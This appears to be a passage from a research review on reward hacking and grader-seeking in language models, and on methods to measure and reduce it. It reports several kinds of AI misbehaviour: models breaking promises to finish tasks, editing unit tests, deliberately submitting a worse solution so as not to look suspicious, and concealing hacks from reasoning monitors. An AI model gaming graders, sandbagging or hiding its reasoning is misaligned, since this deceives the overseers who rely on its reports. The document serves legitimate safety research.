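| The user dislikes assurances | Still gives assurances | Drops them if it expects the grader to agree with the user | Drops them and still tests the inequality |
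| A program needs only a step number | Adds headings and a verdict | Gives a bare number, perhaps a guess | Gives the number of the step that fails |

If the model expects a check, it may repair the inequality whether it is seeking approval or doing real work, so the repair can't distinguish between the two. The remark about assurances distinguishes a reflex from both, but the researcher has to score style and checking separately, because a model can sound more modest without testing anything. Claude Fable 5 reportedly tends to explain why a habit is annoying and then repeat it, which would count as a reflex here if a controlled test confirmed it.

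A model that calls both versions of the proof valid may be responding by reflex, or it may be trying to check the proof but unable to do the algebra. To distinguish these, the researcher should ask the model separately whether the inequality holds for a particular value. If it answers correctly and still calls both proofs valid, lack of ability is a poor explanation.

A single changed answer is also weak evidence, because the model can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Reliably telling a 60% rate of "valid" verdicts from a 40% rate takes about 100 answers to each version, preferably spread over many proofs.

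### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more basic problem is that the model may recognise an odd remark in the prompt as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a prompt in which a grader's preference conflicted with the users'. The model sided with the users, but wrote in its reasoning that graders would reward this.

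They therefore train the belief into the model. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, continues a model's training on invented memos, news articles, manuals and other texts that all treat some claim as true. One set describes a world where OpenAI's code grader scores list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, higher than for-loops. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, because a model trained on such examples might simply imitate them.

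A single belief of this kind was not enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions.

So the researchers set two authorities against each other and trained two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ while another authority $D$ prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers with the feature, then

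$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. If the first copy writes comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. A general tendency to write comprehensions raises both rates, so it largely cancels out.

Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so most of the results use log-odds instead:

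$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R(G_f, D_{\neg f})}{1-R(G_f, D_{\neg f})} - \ln\frac{R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}{1-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}$$

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The features were comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. Six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions made 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint, or 144 in all.

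Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's lead over each of the three other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, but they should also have grown if later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents. The growth in the grader's lead was clear on short Python tasks and on a test that involves breaking a promise. It was smaller and less certain on two other tests, including one with realistic programming exercises.

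The researchers also used the promise test to study honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

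| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, 87% was close to the rate before it received any of the documents, so only the documents describing a grader that rewards honesty had a large effect. We would expect this if the model already assumed that graders reward finishing the task. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because all of them discuss honesty. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

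To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly showed which authority each copy was trained to please. On three other tests, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

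They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the unit tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. For comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The synthetic documents never mention editing tests, so a model that had learned only to do that would not be expected to change how it writes lists.

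The gap compares the grader with one other authority and doesn't measure the absolute level of approval-seeking. It can be positive even if neither authority influences the model much, or because the documents about the grader were more believable. Something the researchers didn't test, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec, might influence the model more than the grader does. Differences between the documents can't explain why the gap grew over training, because every checkpoint was given the same ones, but that growth comes from a single run.

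A gap near zero is harder to interpret than a large one. It could come from a model with a fixed coding style or from one that writes whatever code suits the task. It could also mean that the documents didn't work, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their recipe many times before models used the new beliefs reliably. The later study that repeated the test on Olmo 3 found no effect, so its result is ambiguous in the same way. The method can therefore detect pursuit of approval, but distinguishing a fixed style from code chosen to suit the task requires another test, such as the repaired inequality.

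The same design could test stylistic tics. One copy would learn that LLM judges reward announcements of honesty while users dislike them, and the other would learn the reverse. If the announcements are a reflex, both copies should make them about equally often.

### Whether the reasoning determines the answer

Current models usually write out reasoning before they answer. One way to test whether the answer depends on that reasoning is to cut it short. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem, so a model that has found a loophole can secure its reward early in its reasoning. The paper's measure, TRACE, stops the reasoning at different points, has the model answer from what it has written so far, and records the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning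 kept.

Suppose two models both earn 0.9 when they can finish reasoning:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that solves the problem | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| Model that uses a loophole | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.775 |

In one experiment, researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. The model learned to exploit the loophole, and it earned reward much earlier in its reasoning than a model that hadn't learned to cheat. The length of the reasoning didn't reveal this difference, so the cheating model may have kept writing long after it had done enough to earn the reward.

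A model can have a high area without cheating, because an easy problem needs little reasoning and the model may remember the answer to a hard one. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* therefore compares the area with a baseline and looks for models that need less reasoning than expected on harder problems. A test with mostly flawed proofs also needs a baseline, because a model can score well without reasoning by always answering "invalid".

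For style, it would help to plot two curves, one of the training grader's score and one of the share of correct verdicts. If cutting the reasoning halves accuracy but hardly changes the grader's score, the model is using its reasoning to solve the problem even though the grader barely rewards this. If neither changes, the reasoning after the cut contributes little to either.

Researchers can also corrupt the model's written reasoning. Suppose the model has written that the inequality fails when $x = 2$. The researcher changes "fails" to "holds" and lets the model continue. If the model now calls the proof valid, its verdict depended on the written check. If it notices the mistake and repeats the calculation, it is still checking whether the inequality holds. If it calls the proof invalid without mentioning the contradiction, the verdict probably came from somewhere else, such as a calculation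 it didn't write down or a habit of calling proofs invalid. As a control, the researcher should also make harmless edits of about the same size, since any edit may confuse the model.

These tests show whether the reasoning affects the answer, but not what the model is trying to achieve. A model could reason carefully about what its grader will reward, and cutting or corrupting that reasoning would also change its answer.

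### Shortcuts to correct answers

A model can answer a problem correctly without doing the work the problem was meant to require. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a correct solution as a shortcut if, at an essential step, the model guessed, searched or relied on memory instead of deriving the result. For example, one model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulphate and checked that its metal content matched, but never calculated the metal content of the other possible salts.

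A different method doesn't count as a shortcut if experts would accept it. Citing a standard theorem is legitimate, and so is trying every candidate when the list is complete.

Ren and colleagues used a panel of three models to judge whether solutions were shortcuts. Experts first labelled 300 solutions without knowing what an earlier AI judge had decided. The team used 180 of the labels to refine the panel's instructions and kept 120 for a final test. The panel decided by majority, but no model judged its own solutions. When one of the three had written the solution, the other two had to agree before it counted as a shortcut.

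The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. The table shows the results of five models on the two harder groups.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers reached by a shortcut | Correct answers without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
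| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 gave the most correct answers, but Kimi-K3 gave the most correct answers without using a shortcut. Gemini's low rate may be partly due to the voting rule, because Gemini was on the panel and only the other two judges assessed its solutions.

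The panel agreed with the experts on about 75% of the labelled solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel flagged fewer of these solutions than the experts did. But a judge with those error rates would overestimate any true rate below about 30%. The labelled sample contained extra suspicious cases, so its error rates may not apply to the other solutions. However, a separate correction, based on the earlier judge's errors, raised the estimates for the three strongest models at the time.

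The definition of a shortcut is also open to dispute. One task was to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes that worked. The paper counts this as a shortcut because the model searched instead of using number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so multiplying the primes proves that the answer is right, which is enough for a user who just wanted the primes.

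The researchers also ran something close to an invariance test. They told three of the models that shortcuts weren't acceptable and allowed them to say they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest version of this instruction, the shortcut rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but correct answers without a shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. A milder version reduced the shortcut rate to 12.6% without reducing the number of properly derived answers.

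The models used most of these shortcuts much less once the instructions changed, so most don't seem to be automatic. Some may only have become harder to detect, because the instructions and the judge used the same criteria. On competition mathematics, another version of the instruction raised the share of correct answers without a shortcut from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could sometimes derive an answer they would otherwise have guessed.

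Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning encourages such shortcuts. If the reward depends only on the final answer, guessing and checking always has a better chance of earning it than giving up. This follows from how the reward works, but they didn't train a model to test whether it explains the behaviour. Models might also learn to guess from human writing, or guess because they are stuck. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts than older ones. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. If reinforcement learning does encourage shortcuts, other parts of training can apparently counteract that effect.

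### Why written reasoning is an imperfect witness

An audit like this depends on what the model writes, which can look like careful work when it isn't. In one solution, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The AI judge accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was $23^2 \times 1867$.

Reasoning can still be very revealing. Højmark and colleagues describe an o3 checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number and also given a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. They also cite an episode in which Claude Mythos Preview, after obtaining the correct answers without permission, submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

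The absence of such statements is much weaker evidence. On tests designed to reveal approval-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so they sometimes acted for the grader without mentioning it. A model can also discuss a grader at length and then do something unrelated.

Training can widen the difference between what a model does and what it writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was cheating less.

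Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell by only about 10%. The 61% fall in hacking terms would then mostly reflect a change in vocabulary.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although we can't tell from two small runs how large the effect would be elsewhere. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still outperforms all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. When a model is better at this, the absence of any mention of a grader is weaker evidence that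 the model isn't considering one.

### Reading internal activity

Researchers use probes to look for information that a model may not write down. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For example, researchers can train one on activations from texts that do and don't involve a grader, then use it to estimate from new activations whether the model is representing a grader. The lie detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues used to label answers worked in a similar way.

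According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic used an activation monitor on Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Probes on Claude Fable 5 showed that it internally distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from those that weren't, and that this distinction became stronger during training.

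False alarms matter more when few episodes involve awareness of a grader. Suppose the model is aware of a grader in 5% of episodes, and a probe detects 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only about half of the flagged episodes will involve awareness.

A probe may also learn to detect unit tests instead of grader awareness if all its training examples about graders mention unit tests. When a probe detects grader awareness but an LLM judge finds no sign of it in the transcript, the model may be hiding its awareness, or the probe may be responding to something else. Testing the probe on examples that mention unit tests without grading, or grading without unit tests, can help distinguish these explanations.

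A probe for true and false statements could help explain why the model wrongly calls the faulty proof valid. If the probe indicates that the model represents the inequality as false, the model may have the information it needs but fail to use or report it. If the probe finds nothing, the model may never have tested the inequality, or the probe may have missed the result.

Even a correct probe shows only that the model represents something. Researchers can test whether the representation affects the model's answer by suppressing it, as Anthropic did when it made Claude's self-praise less frequent. They could also suppress the model's representation of being graded while it checks proofs. If the model then finds fewer false inequalities, its checking depended partly on that representation, and it may check less carefully when it sees no sign of a grader.

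## Changing training so that real engagement pays

A developer whose model habitually calls faulty proofs valid can make the score depend more on substance, make careful answers more common among the samples, or directly reduce the reward for the shortcut. The right choice depends on how often the model attempts careful work and whether that work already scores higher than the shortcut.

### Reward models trained to ignore known shortcuts

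Fein and colleagues subtracted a bias from a finished reward model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduces PRISM, which builds the correction into the reward model's training instead. PRISM is based on the idea that a reward shouldn't change when only an answer's style changes.

The developer starts by listing the suspected shortcuts and measuring them in every training answer. Simple counts give the length and the variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o scores features such as tone and sycophancy from 0 to 10. For each pair of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, PRISM then computes how similar the two are in these features:

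$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\left(-\frac{(\phi_j(y_w)-\phi_j(y_l))^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the measured value of feature $j$, $\omega_j$ sets how large a difference counts as large, and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. $K$ is 1 if the answers match in every feature and close to 0 if they differ greatly. The reward model $r$ learns by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)-\lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2$$

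averaged over the pairs. Without $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, this is the usual training loss for a reward model. The $\lambda_1$ term demands a wider gap between the scores when two answers are alike in style, and the model can only widen that gap by finding some other difference between them. The $\lambda_2$ term penalises the correlation $\rho_j$ between the reward and each feature across a batch of answers.

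The penalty on correlations probably has more effect than the reweighting of pairs. Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, and at that value a pair with matching style and a score gap of 1 gets only about 7% extra weight in the update.

They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 800,000 pairs. It scored 87.8% on RewardBench, while a standard reward model of the same size, from the project that assembled the data, scored 84.7%. On answers from *RM-Bench*, their model's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy.

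Yet the PRISM model scored 90.6% on the easy comparisons in *RM-Bench* and 46.9% on the hard ones, where the wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on both. One possible explanation is that *RM-Bench* also varies Markdown formatting, which was not among the listed features. Another is that the reward model favours longer answers to some prompts and shorter answers to others, which can produce a correlation of zero across many prompts.

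PRISM can correct only the shortcuts that a developer thinks to list, and a careless list could make the reward worse by penalising it for tracking substance. The features that Ye and colleagues extracted, for example, included creativity and helpfulness, which are at least partly matters of substance rather than style.

### Better evidence and better rubrics

Changing what an LLM judge must do before it gives credit can also make it harder to fool. When *OPD Before RL* required the judge to quote from the answers, those that merely claimed to meet the rubric lost most of their marks. But it used this stricter judge to regrade answers after the shortcut had developed. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to supply something to quote. For the faulty proof, it might write that it had tried $x = 2$ and that the inequality held. Unless the judge also did the calculation, it could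 quote that sentence accurately and still give credit wrongly.

Developers can look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use language models to attack each rubric and then repair it. An attacker model writes an answer intended to meet every criterion despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the training grader gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are still intact. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without a revision.

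In one of their examples, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. With the faulty proof, the attacker might explain every step clearly but never test the inequality. If the judge recognises that omission as a defect, the repair would add a criterion requiring the answer to identify the false inequality.

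The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and the repaired rubrics reached 77.1%. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. Repair added few criteria (the average went from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark), so the improvement came from better criteria.

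They then trained three small models with rubrics for 2,000 user questions. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. For Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest competing method won slightly more comparisons on AlpacaEval (40.0% against 39.6%), but the repaired rubrics led 33.6% to 31.9% after an adjustment for length. This suggests the competing method gained more from long answers.

These are indirect signs of less reward hacking, since the final scores came from another LLM judge and don't show whether reward and quality diverged during training. The repairs also depend on the models that make them. If the quality judge mistakes a sound answer for a defective one, that error enters the rubric. The rubric then stays fixed as training changes the policy.

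### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, instead change the rubric at every training step. Their method borrows from dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. The judge marks each answer against every criterion in the rubric.
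3. The algorithm drops a random fraction $f$ of the criteria, but always keeps at least three. All 16 answers share the same selection.
4. Each answer's reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that it meets.
5. The algorithm computes advantages and updates the policy as usual. At the next step, it draws a new selection.

In symbols, with $m_k = 1$ for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the reward is

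$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it. Sharing the selection matters because advantages compare answers within a group. If each answer had its own selection, one could score higher just because it faced easier criteria. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, and tests always use the full rubric.

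Many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized". A model can meet that criterion on every prompt by opening with a tidy summary, and a fixed rubric rewards it at every step. Suppose two answers differ only in this summary. If half the criteria are dropped at random, the answer with the summary scores higher about half the time, and otherwise the two tie. An answer that is better on five separate criteria loses its lead only if all five are dropped, which happens about 3% of the time. Because the algorithm divides by the spread of the scores, a lead on one criterion counts as much as a lead on five. Broad improvements therefore get about twice as much reinforcement as the template, while a fixed rubric would reinforce both equally.

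Yang and colleagues give a related argument about noise. Before the division by the spread, dropout shrinks every answer's expected lead by the same factor, $1-f$, but it adds the most noise to leads that depend on a single criterion. They present this as a motivation for the method and don't claim to have shown that it is why the method works.

To test the method, they trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, also graded answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. In science, the score from Sonnet fell 21.5 points from its peak. By then the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to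 the length limit.

The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Test and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

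In science, dropping half the criteria also reduced the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but the stronger judge rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5% for the largest model. Scores on the full training rubrics stayed about the same. At the last of these steps, gains in science were largest on criteria requiring comparisons, limitations and impact, which a template can't easily supply.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the largest model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped the run without dropout at its peak would have had 67.5%, well above the 57.4% that the run with dropout averaged late in training. But finding the peak requires a trusted independent score, and the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Dropout is most useful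 to developers who can't check often enough to know when to stop.

The smaller differences in the table may be chance, since nearly every figure comes from a single run. The researchers repeated one setting, the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2%, and the other averaged 23.1%, no better than the run without dropout. The science gains for the 8B model are more than twice as large as the difference between those two runs.

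On the medical task with the largest model, dropping between 20% and 50% of the criteria helped, but dropping 60% lowered the score by half a point, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. An alternative method, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ, scored 27.0%, worse than the ordinary rubric. This weighting may concentrate the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

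Rubrics often state one requirement several times. If two criteria both reward a tidy structure, dropping each one independently half the time removes both only about a quarter of the time. So the researchers tried Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and size. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the second runs of a medical setting that was run twice. In the first runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

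### Making careful answers easier to find

All of these changes to the grader depend on the policy sometimes doing careful work. If it almost never does, the developer can start with easier problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved for one artificial task that enough short examples let a model learn a procedure it would otherwise practically never find. In practice, the policy learns most from problems it solves about half the time, because 99% of groups of eight answers then contain both a success and a failure to compare.

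Easy problems stop being useful for training once the model has learned them, and Nguyen and colleagues found that training only on easy problems can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. A developer could add longer proofs as accuracy on short ones improves. They could also keep the numbers of valid and faulty proofs about equal, so that a model that always gives the same verdict is right only about half the time.

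A warm start is more direct. Before reinforcement learning begins, the developer collects careful answers from a stronger model and trains the policy to imitate them, a form of distillation. If this raises the share of careful answers from 1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight that contain at least one rises from 8% to 57%. Reinforcement learning can then compare careful answers with superficial ones in most groups.

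The policy also imitates the teacher's faults. The model in *OPD Before RL* that later filled its answers with empty claims had first been trained to imitate a teacher that was told to maximise its rubric score. A developer should therefore filter the teacher's answers for correctness and avoid showing the teacher the grader's criteria. Even then, the policy may learn to write something that looks like a worked solution before it can solve the problem, and reinforcement learning will reward this if the grader doesn't check the steps.

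### Penalising or filtering shortcuts

If developers know what a shortcut looks like, they can run a monitor during training and either give the answers it flags a low score or remove them from the batch.

Suppose a judge gives full marks to both an unchecked verdict and a careful answer. A monitor tries to flag unchecked verdicts, and flagged answers score 0. The monitor is equally accurate on both kinds of answer. The table shows the average scores, including for a hard problem where careful work succeeds only 40% of the time and otherwise scores 0.

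| Monitor accuracy | Unchecked verdict | Careful answer, easy problem | Careful answer, hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

On easy problems, careful work gets a higher reward than an unchecked verdict even with a poor monitor. On hard problems, the unchecked verdict still gets a slightly higher reward when the monitor is right 70% of the time, so developers need the most accurate monitors where honest work most often fails.

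Removing flagged answers is a weaker remedy than penalising them, which can push the policy away from the shortcut. In this example, an unchecked verdict that gets past the monitor on an easy problem still scores as much as a careful answer, so the update doesn't favour either. If the shortcut scores higher than careful work, filtering out 90% of its uses only makes the policy learn it more slowly.

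The table also assumes that the monitor's mistakes are random. In training, the policy repeats whatever the monitor misses, so a monitor's accuracy at the start may overstate its accuracy later. The small training run in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report points to this risk. When training put pressure on its written reasoning, the model mentioned reward hacking less often, but signs of hacking in its solutions became more common.

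Results from coding tasks may not carry over to style. If a model can earn full marks by overwriting the function that tests its program, a monitor can look for the overwritten function. Empty assurances are harder to detect because the same words can also be honest. "I checked the inequality and it fails" is a shortcut in one answer and an honest report in another, and only someone who repeats the check can tell which. A monitor that flags particular phrases is more reliable, but the model can switch to synonyms. Penalties should therefore transfer best to stock phrases that no user needs, such as standard closing lines.

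### When one correction strengthens another bias

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) raise the more general objection that shortcuts tend to occur together, so correcting one can push the policy towards another. They also argue that the usual tests can't detect this. The methods they criticise include the correction from *One Bias After Another*, which was also led by Fein and Lamparth.

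Their argument is easiest to follow with two biases. Suppose a reward model gives points for quality, length and confidence, and a developer removes the points for length. Each bonus also affects features that correlate with it. If the starting model's longer answers contain more hedging, the old bonus for length was holding confidence down. Without it, confidence rises, even though the bonus for confidence hasn't changed. In a simple model with normally distributed features, the changes are

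$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\sigma a}{\beta}$$

where $a$ is the old bonus for length and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In that model's answers, $\rho$ is the correlation of length with confidence and $\sigma$ its correlation with quality. With $a = \beta = 1$, the same correction can have four different results:

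| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

If the developer tests the corrected reward model on a benchmark of answers written by other models, the scores are the same in all four rows, because the rows differ only in the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a fixed set can tell the four rows apart, even if the set includes the true quality of every answer. The proof shows that this kind of test can fail, but it doesn't show that most corrections fail. It also relies on the benchmark answers not coming from the starting policy, which is normal for public benchmarks.

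They found a real case by training Llama-3.2-3B with a Skywork reward model and a length penalty, using four random seeds at each penalty strength. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the decline.

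Hedges add words, and Fein and colleagues found that this reward model already penalises them, so the rise in confidence is expected. It is less clear that optimising for confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, and a crude penalty on length may harm factual answers in other ways. The experiment shows that the correction had harmful effects outside its target, but it doesn't cleanly separate substitution from overcorrection.

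In another experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers to the same prompt. They applied a published correction that estimates the trend between length and reward and subtracts it. The correction appeared to work on AlpacaEval prompts, where it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037.

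That figure pools answers to different prompts, while selection compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models now preferred shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than the original bias. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five preferred longer answers, and the four newer ones did so more strongly than before. The quality of the selected answers rose in some cases and fell in others, and with one reward model, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points. In the same experiments, the correction from *One Bias After Another* still improved results for four of the five reward models.

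To show that a fix works, a developer has to look at what the policy writes after training with it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running the original and corrected rewards from the same starting model, by best-of-N or a short training run, and comparing the answers. Quality should rise by an independent measure, and features that the correction didn't target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy, should stay about the same. The developer should repeat the comparison with a second, unrelated starting model, because the result can depend on the starting model. If quality falls, the developer can try weaker versions of the correction. If one improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful.

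A survey of 30 published methods found none with all the evidence needed to rule out substitution. For twelve of them, researchers had measured an improvement in the policy's answers but had not tracked enough of the other features. Even a complete report would rule out substitution only among the measured features.

By this standard, PRISM's near-zero correlations are weak evidence because they come from a fixed set of answers. Its developers also found that policies chosen or trained with it won more comparisons at moderate length. That finding is more relevant, but a rise in confidence could have gone unnoticed. The results for *Rubric Dropout* are stronger on this point because an independent judge graded the policy's outputs throughout training.

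The objection applies most directly to corrections that subtract a feature from the score. If the grader instead learns to check the inequality, a wrong verdict loses marks in any style, so the policy gains less reward by switching from long answers to confident ones. Training a judge on expert ratings, as in the work on philosophical critiques, can have this effect if the ratings reflect errors that the judge can recognise.

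### Training on reasons

A fix can also be too narrow when developers train on examples instead of changing a grader. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic found that training on prompts close to its test prompts fixed the tested behaviour but didn't improve results on a held-out assessment. Training on the reasons for good behaviour generalised better.

This didn't test graders, so it doesn't show that explaining the reasons for a rubric to a model would stop it from exploiting a faulty one. It does suggest that a developer could extend the warm start for the faulty proof by adding explanations of why an untested verdict is no use to someone who needs to know whether a proof holds. Testing the model on proofs with other kinds of error, and on tasks that aren't proofs, would show whether it had learned more than to test inequalities.
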